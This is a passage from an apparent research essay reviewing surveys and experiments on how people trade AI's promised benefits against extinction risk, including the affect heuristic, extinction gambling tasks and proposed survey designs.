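Optimism about AI also goes together with a wish for regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 1,013 AI experts were more hopeful than the public but shared its desire for more regulation. They also cite a study of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high benefits and high risks, about twice the share among the public. Among ordinary Americans in the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it, so at least 22% held both views.

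The Future of Life Institute's pollsters tested how much people knew about what AI can already do. Those who knew the most were more likely than those who knew the least to call abundance a good reason to build superhuman AI (71% against 54%) and to call possible extinction a good reason not to build it (79% against 48%). If expecting benefits makes people less cautious, the effect isn't strong enough to stop well-informed people from taking both the benefits and the risk seriously.

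Support for continued development is highest among people with a stake in the technology. About 16% of adults in that survey wanted companies to develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible or through normal business processes. Two-thirds of this group were men, and 22% worked in the technology industry. They may tolerate the risk because they expect large benefits, but the causation could also run the other way, since someone whose salary depends on AI has a reason to believe in the benefits and play down the danger.

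Jones's models imply that poorer people should accept more risk for growth. But a Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) conducted in April found that Americans on lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat, while those on higher incomes tended to see it as a benefit. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, an immediate pause until safety is proven was the second most popular policy among households earning under $50,000 but wasn't in the top three among those earning over $100,000. The most likely explanation is that poorer people don't expect to receive the money from that growth. If so, nobody has credibly offered them Jones's bargain, and their answers don't amount to rejecting it.

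Experience with AI could also produce a correlation by itself. In a March 2026 poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026), 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62% of those who had watched others use AI but never tried it. Using AI might make people more hopeful, or hopeful people might be more willing to try it.

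Comparisons between countries have the same problem. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research, found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. This would be expected if hope for rapid growth made people tolerant of risk, but these countries also differ in how fast they have been growing, how much people trust their governments and how much they have heard about extinction. People can also be positive about AI in general without being willing to risk everyone's life for it.

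Polls taken at one moment can't show whether wanting the benefits leads people to accept the risk or accepting the risk leads them to want the benefits. Researchers can test this better with experiments in which they tell a random half of the participants about the benefits.

### The question pollsters haven't asked

No pollster with a representative sample seems to have asked people for the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for a specific benefit. Haggstrom's guess that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance for a life of 1,000 years is therefore untested, as is any claim that the public would accept a much higher risk.

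At a public event at Harvard, the typical audience member put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control at 40% to 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. People who choose to attend such an event aren't typical of the public, and their estimates don't show how much risk they would accept.

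Even estimates of the risk depend on how the question is asked. In one American survey, about 66% of people called extinction from AI "not at all likely". When the same research team later asked for the percentage chance by 2100, the average was 26%, though a minority of very high answers raised it. A survey about acceptable risk would have to account for this, since someone who writes "10%" may mean little more than "not much".

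A usable survey question could be worded roughly like this: "Suppose a government could launch an AI that would either give everyone now alive a thousand healthy years or kill everyone at once. If the government doesn't launch it, nobody ever builds such an AI, and life goes on as it is now. What is the highest chance of everyone dying at which you would want the government to launch it?"

The pollster has to rule out waiting for a safer system, because otherwise people's answers would reflect their views about delay as well as the highest risk they would accept. The pollster also has to explain that the risk is a one-time total and that everyone gets the treatment. Respondents must be able to answer zero. To help them judge small probabilities, the pollster could offer a list of choices, such as one in a million, one in 1,000, one in 100 and one in ten, with the expected number of deaths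 beside each.

Surveys should randomly assign respondents to groups and describe a different benefit to each. One group could hear about the thousand years, another about 20 extra years and a third about ten times today's income. If all three groups gave the same risk limit, the size of the benefit would not be affecting their answers, and the cutoff formula would describe their thinking poorly. If the limits rose with the benefit, researchers could use the formula to calculate how much respondents value success. A limit of 20%, for example, would mean they value it 25% more than life as it is.

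That conversion works only if people are thinking about their own lives. Someone might answer zero because she wants humanity to survive or thinks nobody has the right to risk the lives of other people's children. To test for this, the pollster could ask another group about a pill that offers the same thousand years but risks only the life of the person who takes it. Someone who would accept a 10% risk from the pill and none from the AI wants a longer life but objects to putting everyone else at risk to get it.

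## Whether hearing about benefits lowers the risk people see

Suppose someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% hears that AI could cure ageing, and becomes keener to see it built. She may still put the chance at 10% but decide that a cure is worth the risk. Or the prospect of a cure may make AI seem less dangerous, so that she lowers her estimate to 2%. A pollster who asks only whether companies should pause would get the same answer from her in both cases.

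### Accepting a risk and underestimating it

Suppose Ann and Ben both think a successful AI would make the future 25% better. By the cutoff formula, they should accept an extinction risk of up to 20%. Both put the risk at 30%, so they oppose a launch. Then they read an article about how AI could lengthen life. It persuades Ann that success would make the future 50% better, which raises her cutoff to 33%. She still puts the risk at 30%, but she now supports the launch. Ben still expects a 25% improvement, but he feels warmer about AI after reading the article and lowers his estimate of the risk to 15%, so he now supports the launch too.

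Ann's reasoning is sound if the article was right about the benefits. Ben has made a mistake by his own standards, because if the risk is still 30%, a launch is worth 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.875 to him, and going without AI is worth 1.

Ben's new estimate would be reasonable if the benefit were evidence about the risk. Ten years of running hospitals without a serious accident would be evidence that an AI was both useful and fairly safe. A forecast of what a much more powerful AI could do isn't evidence that it would be safe. If Jones is right that AI is most likely to endanger everyone in the scenarios where it makes people richest, a forecast of bigger benefits should raise Ben's estimate.

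### The affect heuristic

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing by their overall feeling about it. "Affect" is psychologists' word for a feeling that something is good or bad. Someone who likes nuclear power, for example, will tend to rate it as both safe and useful.

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship*, found that the riskier people consider an activity or technology, the less benefit they tend to see in it. The pattern was robust and was linked to how much a person liked the activity or technology overall.

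Real risks and benefits probably don't follow this pattern. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argue that the two should, if anything, rise together, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, although cigarettes are an exception.

Another explanation doesn't involve feelings. A person asked to rate the risk of nuclear power may subtract its benefits from its dangers and report the difference. After learning about a new benefit she would, like Ben, give a lower risk rating, even though, like Ann, she thought an accident just as likely as before.

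Finucane and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by putting people under time pressure. Subtracting benefits from dangers takes thought, so hurried people should do it less and rely more on their feelings. The researchers had 54 first-year psychology students in Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, including bicycles and pesticides. About half the students could take as long as they liked. The others had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a countdown on the screen.

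A correlation of −1 would mean that students who saw more risk in an item always saw less benefit in it, and 0 would mean no link. The average correlation across the 23 items was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. The figures were −0.71 and +0.07 for alcohol, and −0.30 and −0.07 for nuclear power.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Each group had fewer than 30 students, so the figures for single items are very rough, and only five of the 23 differences were statistically significant. Correlations calculated from each student's own ratings averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference that only approached significance. If the effect is real, it could matter for opinion polls, since people who answer online questions for small rewards have little reason to think for long.

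### Telling people only one side

The second experiment more closely resembles what happens when people hear about AI's benefits. Finucane and colleagues asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. Depending on the student's group, all three texts said that the risk was high, the risk was low, the benefit was high or the benefit was low. No text covered both risk and benefit.

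Students read a text saying that nuclear power had a good safety record and that federal regulators watched it closely. Their average rating of the risk then fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of the benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text gave no new information about benefits.

The texts moved the rating they were about in the intended direction in only half of the 657 cases. Among those cases, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45%, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

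Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance and excluded anyone who guessed the purpose of the study. For each text, the table gives the average change in the rating that the text did not discuss.

| What the text said | Rating it did not discuss | Average change |
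|---|---|---|
| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |

Three of the four results fit the affect heuristic. The exception is that the text about low benefits didn't make the technologies seem riskier. It also didn't have this effect for two of the three technologies in the original experiment. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may sense that a useless technology is unlikely to be very dangerous, since nobody would tolerate a technology that was both.

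The most relevant result for AI is that perceived risk fell by 0.62 points after people read about benefits. The drop is real but modest, and nobody can convert it into a change in probability. A person who lowers her risk rating for nuclear power from 7 to 6 might have halved her estimate of the chance of a meltdown or not changed it at all.

Reading about high risks had a larger effect than reading about benefits, lowering perceived benefits by one point, so the bias can also work against a technology. If the same happens with AI, people who hear mainly about extinction may underestimate what AI could do for medicine.

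Neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect because, as Efendic and colleagues point out, nobody measured whether the texts changed people's feelings and whether those feelings then changed the ratings. Some people may read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Others may have learned from the text on nuclear power's benefits that it already supplied a substantial share of American electricity, and reasonably concluded that something so widely used was fairly safe. Nobody can draw that conclusion about superintelligence, because it doesn't exist yet.

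The inverse pattern doesn't depend on people comparing their own ratings of risk and benefit. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, had young Swedish adults rate 64 activities. Some rated only the risks, some only the benefits and some both. Across the activities, the correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.86 when different people gave the two ratings and −0.85 when the same people gave both. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the list ran from taking ecstasy to reading a book, and some activities really are both more dangerous and less useful than others. Among people who rated both, the average correlation within one person's ratings was −0.50.

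Efendic and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Raue and colleagues that did not find this pattern. They also cite later work by Efendic in which people's judgments of risk were affected more by the examples they had been recalling than by their feelings.

### The same pattern with AI

A survey can reveal an inverse relationship between perceived risks and benefits only if it asks about them separately. Many surveys instead ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) put that question to 1,330 American adults. Someone who answers yes might expect enormous benefits and serious dangers, or small benefits and hardly any danger.

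Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured perceived risk and usefulness separately. They showed a representative sample of 1,100 Germans short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as "AI raises living standards". Each person rated 15 statements, chosen at random from 71, for how likely, risky and useful the development would be and how positive it would be overall.

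People who saw more risk in AI saw much less benefit in it. The correlation was −0.64 across people and −0.52 across the 71 statements. Differences between people in perceived risk account for about 41% of the variation in perceived benefit. So the pattern seen with nuclear power and pesticides holds for AI too, at least in Germany.

Part of the correlation across people arises because the study gave them different sets of statements. Some statements describe plainly bad things, such as criminals misusing AI, and others describe plainly good ones, such as AI improving people's health. Someone who happened to get more of the bad ones would report more risk and less benefit even if her general view of AI were average.

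This probably isn't the main explanation, because it would also apply to AI researchers, and their correlation was much weaker. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the Germans' answers with those of 119 academics who work on AI, most of them also in Germany. Among the academics, the correlation between risk and benefit was −0.30, so perceived risk accounts for only about 9% of the variation in perceived benefit. People who know the subject may be better at judging risk and benefit separately. But the research team recruited the academics through its own contacts and published email addresses, so they may not be typical of the field.

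Among the public, perceived benefits predicted people's overall view of AI about twice as strongly as perceived risks did, and among the academics about three times as strongly. If these relationships are causal, making AI seem more beneficial would improve attitudes more than making it seem less risky by the same amount.

A correlation between the risks and benefits people see in AI may not show that hearing about benefits lowers the risk they see, because it can arise without any bias. A person who thinks AI is unreliable has good reason to expect less help and more harm from it. The survey also asked about risk to the respondent personally, over ten years and across uses from driving to art. A person could worry a lot about AI watching her private life and very little about extinction, or the other way round.

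Studies give mixed results on whether people who know more about AI see less risk in it. Palm and colleagues cite German research by Said and colleagues in which people who knew more about AI saw both lower risks and greater benefits, which fits the inverse pattern. But in the Future of Life Institute's survey, the best-informed Americans were the most likely to take both abundance and extinction seriously.

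### Headlines, slogans and a public talk

To find out whether promises lower the extinction risk people see, researchers have to choose at random who hears the promises. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, though they were studying whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

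Researchers ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

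The warnings about humanity's survival raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which was too uncertain to count as a clear effect after correcting for the number of tests. The warnings didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale after reading about extinction, but there was no drop in the larger third experiment.

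The group that read about AI's benefits is the relevant one for abundance and risk, but the main article gives no figure for how the reading changed their view of catastrophic risk. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers could work it out. Any difference from the control group would still be hard to interpret. The control group read nothing about AI, so the change could come from thinking about AI at all rather than from reading about its benefits.

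The experiment shows that five headlines can shift views of catastrophic risk by about a quarter of a point out of five, for at least a few minutes. It is also evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers. If warnings about one danger don't reduce concern about another, good news may not reduce concern about extinction either, though that is a guess until someone reports the result.

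Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings might move Americans to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them four at a time to 1,063 people, who picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed them fourth out of six.

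This method only ranks messages against each other. A message that comes last may still persuade many people, and someone who believes AI might kill everyone can still find a message about her children's safety more compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own experience, but their test didn't check those explanations.

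They also did not test messages about benefits. If people respond most to what they can picture in their own lives, promises of benefits may have an advantage over warnings of extinction, because most people have known someone with cancer, while extinction caused by machines has no precedent. An advertisement promising a cure could then reduce support for a pause by drawing attention away from the risk, without changing anyone's estimate of it.

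An hour of argument can change people's estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an evening event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the report's two authors, gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction. A moderator then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

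Among the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad ranges and a small shift moved the middle person into the next range. Of the 89, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. People who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

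The event had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to come. Some people may also have raised their answers because the speaker they had just listened to for an hour wanted them to. So the survey can't show how much of the change came from the arguments. It does suggest that newcomers' estimates change easily. If so, an equally good speaker on the benefits might lower them. To find out, organisers could randomly assign people to a talk about longer lives, extinction or another AI topic.

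### When promises might make AI seem more dangerous

Hearing about AI's benefits could also make people see more risk. Some may distrust anyone who offers too much, as some respondents may have when the amateur pollster asked about abundance provided by magic. A company that promised a thousand years of healthy life might arouse the same distrust, especially among people who already think AI companies care mostly about money.

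Others may take the promised benefits as a sign of how powerful AI will be. If AI can cure ageing, it can presumably also design a plague, so a person who had thought of it as a slightly better search engine might come to expect both more good and more harm from it.

These possibilities lead to different predictions about what people would say after reading about AI's benefits.

| Effect of reading about benefits | Estimated chance of extinction | Highest chance worth accepting |
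|---|---|---|
| Success seems more valuable | Same | Higher |
| AI seems more likeable | Lower | Same |
| The promise seems too good to be true | Higher | Same or lower |
| AI seems more powerful | Higher | Higher |

Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by asking about a pause on AI, because support for a pause depends on both the benefits and the risks people expect. They would need to ask for the two percentages separately. They would also need one group to read neutral news about AI and, ideally, another to read about AI's power without any mention of benefits.

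Some evidence supports the idea that seeing AI as powerful makes both its benefits and its risks more credible. In the German survey, people who expected more of the 71 developments to happen saw slightly more risk in them (a correlation of 0.21) and slightly more benefit (0.14). In the first of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, warnings about extinction also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points out of five. The evidence for this effect was weaker in the third experiment.

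In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military uses of AI. As the researchers expected, people who saw greater benefits in AI were more supportive. Unexpectedly, so were people who saw greater risks. The researchers suggest that some people think their country can't do without a dangerous technology. Another possible explanation is that people who see big risks and people who support military AI both believe that AI works. Either way, seeing a danger doesn't always make people want less of the technology, although supporting a military drone is very different from accepting a chance of extinction.

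There is less evidence on distrust. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, described useful services for a public discussion, such as fact-checking and translation, to 1,850 Germans. They randomly varied whether a person or an AI would provide each one. People were less willing to take part when an AI would provide the service, and they expected a worse discussion. So people don't value a benefit the same way when it comes from AI, but the experiment doesn't show whether bigger promises make them more suspicious.

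The reaction also depended on people's existing views of AI. Those who saw large benefits minded its involvement less, and those who saw large risks minded it more. Promises of abundance could divide people in the same way. If optimists became less worried about extinction and sceptics became more worried, the average estimate of the risk might not change, and a researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the promises had no effect.

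## How people choose when a gamble can end everything

Someone who favours launching a dangerous AI may have underestimated the risk or decided to accept it. Psychologists can distinguish between these explanations by telling people the exact odds. They can't expose participants to a real risk of extinction, so they use games in which one bad draw ends a player's chance to earn money.

### The Extinction Gambling Task

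In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (2024), Maier, Harris and colleagues gave people 100 choices between two lotteries. The safe lottery pays a penny half the time and otherwise nothing. The risky one has a 47.5% chance of paying 10 pence, a 47.5% chance of paying nothing and a 5% chance of "extinction", after which the player can't earn any more. In the "Keep" version, extinct players keep what they have already earned. In the "Lose" version, which is complete extinction, they lose that too.

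A safe choice earns 0.5 pence on average and a risky one earns 4.75 pence, so gambling earns 4.25 pence more on the current trial. In the Keep version, gambling also carries a 5% chance of losing all future earnings, so it is worthwhile only when those earnings are below 85 pence (5% of 85 pence is 4.25 pence).

On the last trial there is no future to lose, so everyone should gamble. Working backwards, a player who gambles on each of the last n trials can expect to earn

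95 × (1 − 0.95^n) pence,

which passes 85 pence when n reaches 44. The best plan is to play safe for 56 trials and then gamble 44 times. It earns £1.13 on average, compared with 50 pence for always playing safe and 94 pence for always gambling, although only one player in ten who follows it will reach the end without going extinct.

In the Lose version, past earnings matter as well. A player who intends to play safe from the next trial on should gamble now only if her earnings so far, plus what safe play would still bring, total less than 85 pence. At the start that total is about 50 pence, so gambling makes sense. Each win gives her more to lose, so a lucky player should stop sooner than an unlucky one.

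Someone who had to fix the number of gambles in advance would earn the most on average by choosing about eight. That raises average earnings from 50 to 57 pence, with a 34% risk of losing everything. The trade-off is close to the one in Jones's log-utility example, where society accepts a 33% risk of extinction for a future that is 12% better on average.

The final sample was 157 people who passed comprehension and attention checks. In the Keep version they gambled more towards the end, as they should have, but they also often gambled too early. Around trial 50, when the best plan is still to play safe, they chose the risky lottery about 47% of the time. Yet 23% survived all 100 trials, compared with 10% under the best plan.

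Maier and colleagues take the high survival rate as a sign of risk aversion, but survival depends only on how many times people gamble, not on when. About 29 gambles each would produce a survival rate of 23%, so people gambled too seldom overall and took many of their gambles when they had the most to lose.

In the Lose version, 57% survived, compared with 67% under the best strategy, a difference that could be due to chance. Players became more cautious as the game went on, and so did a simulated player following the best strategy. This match is probably weaker evidence than it looks that people followed that strategy. The simulated player chooses partly at random when the two lotteries are almost equally good, as they are in the early trials, so a person who gambled a few times out of curiosity and then protected her winnings would look much the same.

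*Risky choices with potentially 'fatal' outcomes*, a 2023 conference abstract by Maier, Kellen and colleagues on the same task, reported that people were far too willing to gamble in the early trials and that many quickly went extinct. So the evidence doesn't settle whether people take too much or too little risk overall, though it is more consistent on timing. People seem to understand that losing everything is worse than losing only the future, but they don't protect a long future as carefully as they should.

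### Very small chances of losing everything

Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, studied much smaller risks. They gave each of 519 Americans 3,000 to 7,000 points, worth 30 to 70 cents, and a choice between two options. For some people, one option had about a one in 1,000 chance of wiping out all their points and the other was completely safe. For the rest, both options could wipe out everything, but the riskier one was 15 times as likely to do so.

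People slightly preferred the safe option when there was one. When both options were risky, they strongly preferred the riskier one, which paid more. The number of points they had to lose made little difference to their choices, although the riskier option was better below 5,000 points and worse above that. In a second experiment, the risks were about ten times larger and the riskier option was clearly worse however many points people had, but those choosing only once still tended to pick it when both options were risky.

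People seem to notice whether an option could ruin them but pay much less attention to how likely that is. This could affect how they respond to the case for AI. Some warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Someone who hears that both choices are deadly may stop comparing how deadly they are and pick the one with the bigger potential reward.

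Perfors and Van Dam suggest using the same effect to promote vaccination, by telling people that refusing a vaccine is also risky. This would help people choose the safer option, but with AI the effect could lead them to choose the more dangerous one.

### Paying to reduce the risk

*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a related game of 100 trials in which the risk of extinction was 2.5%, 5% or 10%. Extinction took away a player's whole bonus and any chance of earning more. Before each draw, players could spend some of their earnings to reduce the risk, and every 2 pence halved it for that trial.

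Suppose a player has £2 at stake, including what she has already earned and what she still expects to earn. If the risk is 10%, spending 2 pence cuts it to 5%, which saves her 10 pence on average. A second 2 pence saves 5 pence, and a third saves 2.5 pence. A fourth would save only 1.25 pence, less than the 2 pence it costs, so she should stop after the third. The same reasoning gives the best spending at the other two risk levels.

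| Risk in this trial | Best spending with £2 at stake | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2 pence | 1.25% |
| 5% | 4 pence | 1.25% |
| 10% | 6 pence | 1.25% |

The best strategy is to reduce every risk to the same level, however high it starts. The players instead spent too much on small risks and too little on large ones. They also failed to adjust their spending properly as the game went on, and more of them went extinct than would have under the best strategy.

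Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, found a similar mistake in a different task. They asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent threats to humanity, with the goal of maximizing humanity's chance of surviving all three. People divided the money too evenly, giving too little to the threats humanity was least likely to survive.

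The best way to divide money between threats is hard to see because the chances of survival multiply. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6% (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2% (4% × 80%). Elga and colleagues told people the factor by which the money would multiply each chance of survival, but their choices didn't improve. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with humanity's overall chance of survival.

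This multiplication matters much less when the risks are small. If the chances of surviving two threats are 99% and 90%, an extra percentage point is worth only about a tenth more for the second threat than for the first. A government that estimated each of its risks at a few per cent could fund whatever reduced them most cheaply. Ignoring the multiplication would be a serious mistake for someone who thinks AI is much more likely than anything else to destroy humanity, because splitting funds evenly would leave the largest danger underfunded.

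### What a lost bonus can show about extinction

In Maier and colleagues' game, a player who goes extinct sees a mushroom cloud on the screen, clicks through the remaining trials and still collects $1.50 for taking part. She has lost perhaps a pound, nobody else is hurt, and she can still spend the money she collects.

The game therefore can't show how much people value their lives or humanity's future. It also leaves out how much better a successful future would be, which is the main disagreement in the decision models. A second pound is worth about as much to most people as the first, so the researchers can reasonably judge players by their average earnings, but nobody can judge a choice about a thousand-year life that way.

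*Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, a study of a different money game, acknowledges that we can learn little about real deprivation from the loss of a small bonus. But it argues that if desperation makes people steal even when the stakes are tiny, the same effect is more plausible when the stakes are high. This argument is weaker for risk-taking, since low stakes may be the reason people gamble in a game.

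Mistakes in reasoning are more likely to carry over from small gambles to catastrophic ones. Someone who ignores the difference between a one-in-10,000 risk and one 15 times as large when 70 cents is at stake may well ignore it when everything is at stake, since she will probably have no better feel for small probabilities. But she would have more reason to think hard or ask for advice, and a government could hire people to do the calculation.

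Players in these games also risk only their own money, whereas the decision to launch an AI would affect everyone. *Stage 1 Registered Report*, a research plan on collective decisions under extinction risk, proposes to compare people playing alone with people playing in groups, where each member may hope that others will pay for safety. It would also test whether teaching people the best strategy or letting the group vote improves decisions more.

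### A good future can make extinction seem worse

Researchers can ask people about human extinction directly in surveys, though respondents have nothing at stake in their answers. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. The study had 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States. The researchers replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace sounds attractive in itself, and lowered the 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem plausible.

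Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying or between 80% and everyone dying. Schubert and colleagues say that people who chose the second difference find extinction "uniquely bad".

Different groups read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that survivors could have a long future. In a fourth, humanity would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression, unless it went extinct.

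| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Very good long future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right that most people see the first difference as greater. They seem to think mainly of the victims, and in the basic version the first difference accounts for 80% of the deaths. The British result from the sterility version supports this explanation, but the American result was too uncertain to count as a clear effect. Among 71 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, 86% of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad even in the basic version.

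The very good future had the largest effect. In Britain, the results for this version and the reminder differed by 27 points, but part of that difference probably came from other changes to the text. The reminder said only that humanity might recover if 80% of people died, while the version with the good future said it would, and added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Both changes make extinction seem worse compared with 80% of people dying.

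Even so, the result is good evidence that promising people a wonderful future need not make them more tolerant of extinction. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future also tended to think extinction would be worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

But the participants weren't choosing whether to gamble. In the version with the good future, humanity only has to survive to get it, without launching anything dangerous. The study shows that people see more to lose when the future is good, but not how much risk they would take for such a future if a gamble were the only way to reach it.

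### How likely extinction must be to come first

People can think extinction would be terrible without putting its prevention above everything else. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans how likely extinction was within 100 years, and how likely it would have to be for prevention to become society's very highest priority. The median answers were 5% and 30%. In a Chinese sample of 143, they were 15% and 40%.

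The 30% isn't a limit on acceptable risk. Someone can think healthcare should come first while extinction is 5% likely, and still refuse to let a company add another 1% to the risk. The question also covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and asteroids, and offered nothing in return for the risk.

People's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. In the same American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, but 71% said extinction would have to be more likely than they estimated to deserve that priority. At least a third therefore contradicted themselves. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

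Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they asked how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. Half the participants first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. This made the scale of extinction more obvious, and the median answer for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. But both groups gave extinction almost the same priority over other issues.

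In the other experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of an event by the harm it would do. The median chance of extinction they required before putting its prevention first was 20%, compared with 22% for untrained participants, and the two groups had the same priorities. The training lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, so even fewer trained participants thought extinction was likely enough to come first.

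People may have fairly fixed priorities and come up with probabilities only when a researcher asks for them. If so, knowing whether someone puts the risk at 5% or 15% would be of little help in predicting which policies she would support. Coleman and colleagues collected these answers between July 2022 and March 2024, well before the public warnings of September 2026. Priorities that a short lesson doesn't change could still change after months of news.

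### A future won and a future lost

The promise of a wonderful future can make people more willing to gamble on a dangerous AI if they need the AI to reach that future. It can make them less willing if they will reach it anyway, because the gamble could then destroy that future but not help them reach it.

The cutoff formula can include both. Suppose a good future is worth G times as much as life as it is now, and has a probability q of arriving without the gamble. Going without AI is then worth q × G + (1 − q), and success is worth G. The highest risk worth taking is

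(1 − q) × (1 − 1/G).

| Chance the good future comes anyway (q) | Cutoff if it is twice as good | Cutoff if it is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% |
| 90% | 5% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

By this formula, a better future alone never lowers the acceptable risk, because it increases the gain from success as well as the loss from extinction. The cutoff falls only if people also become more confident that they can have the good future without gambling. Someone who starts with G = 2 and q = 20% should accept a risk of up to 40%. If an article persuades her that the future could be ten times as good (G = 10) and is 80% likely to come anyway, her cutoff falls to 18%.

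For his main results, Bostrom assumes that q is close to zero for people alive today, whereas Tegmark's hopes for ordinary AI tools imply a high q. Two people could agree on how good the future might be and how dangerous superintelligence is, but disagree about launching it because they give q different values.

The right value of q also depends on a person's age, since a 20-year-old is much more likely than an 80-year-old to live to see a safe treatment for ageing.

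There is some evidence that people's prospects without a gamble affect whether they take it. de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, tested the idea that people's top priority is to keep meeting their basic needs. If so, people who can only just meet those needs should avoid risk, because a loss would be disastrous, while people who can't meet them should gamble, because they have little more to lose.

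Researchers asked 472 adults in Britain and France to choose between a sure sum and a 50% chance of €800. People took fewer gambles the less secure they felt about their home, job and finances, but this trend reversed among the least secure. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers used people's actual incomes and bills, and the gambles were hypothetical, so the evidence is fairly weak. If the pattern is real, a person who is dying or destitute may welcome a gamble on AI, while someone who is just managing may fear it most. That could be another reason Americans on low incomes favour a pause.

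### An experiment to separate the two

A survey could test this by varying whether a good future depends on the gamble. All respondents would read about a government that could launch an AI, with some chance that it kills everyone at once. If the launch succeeded, every household would receive a one-time payment. Respondents would also read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of how long they could live, then state the highest chance of extinction they would accept.

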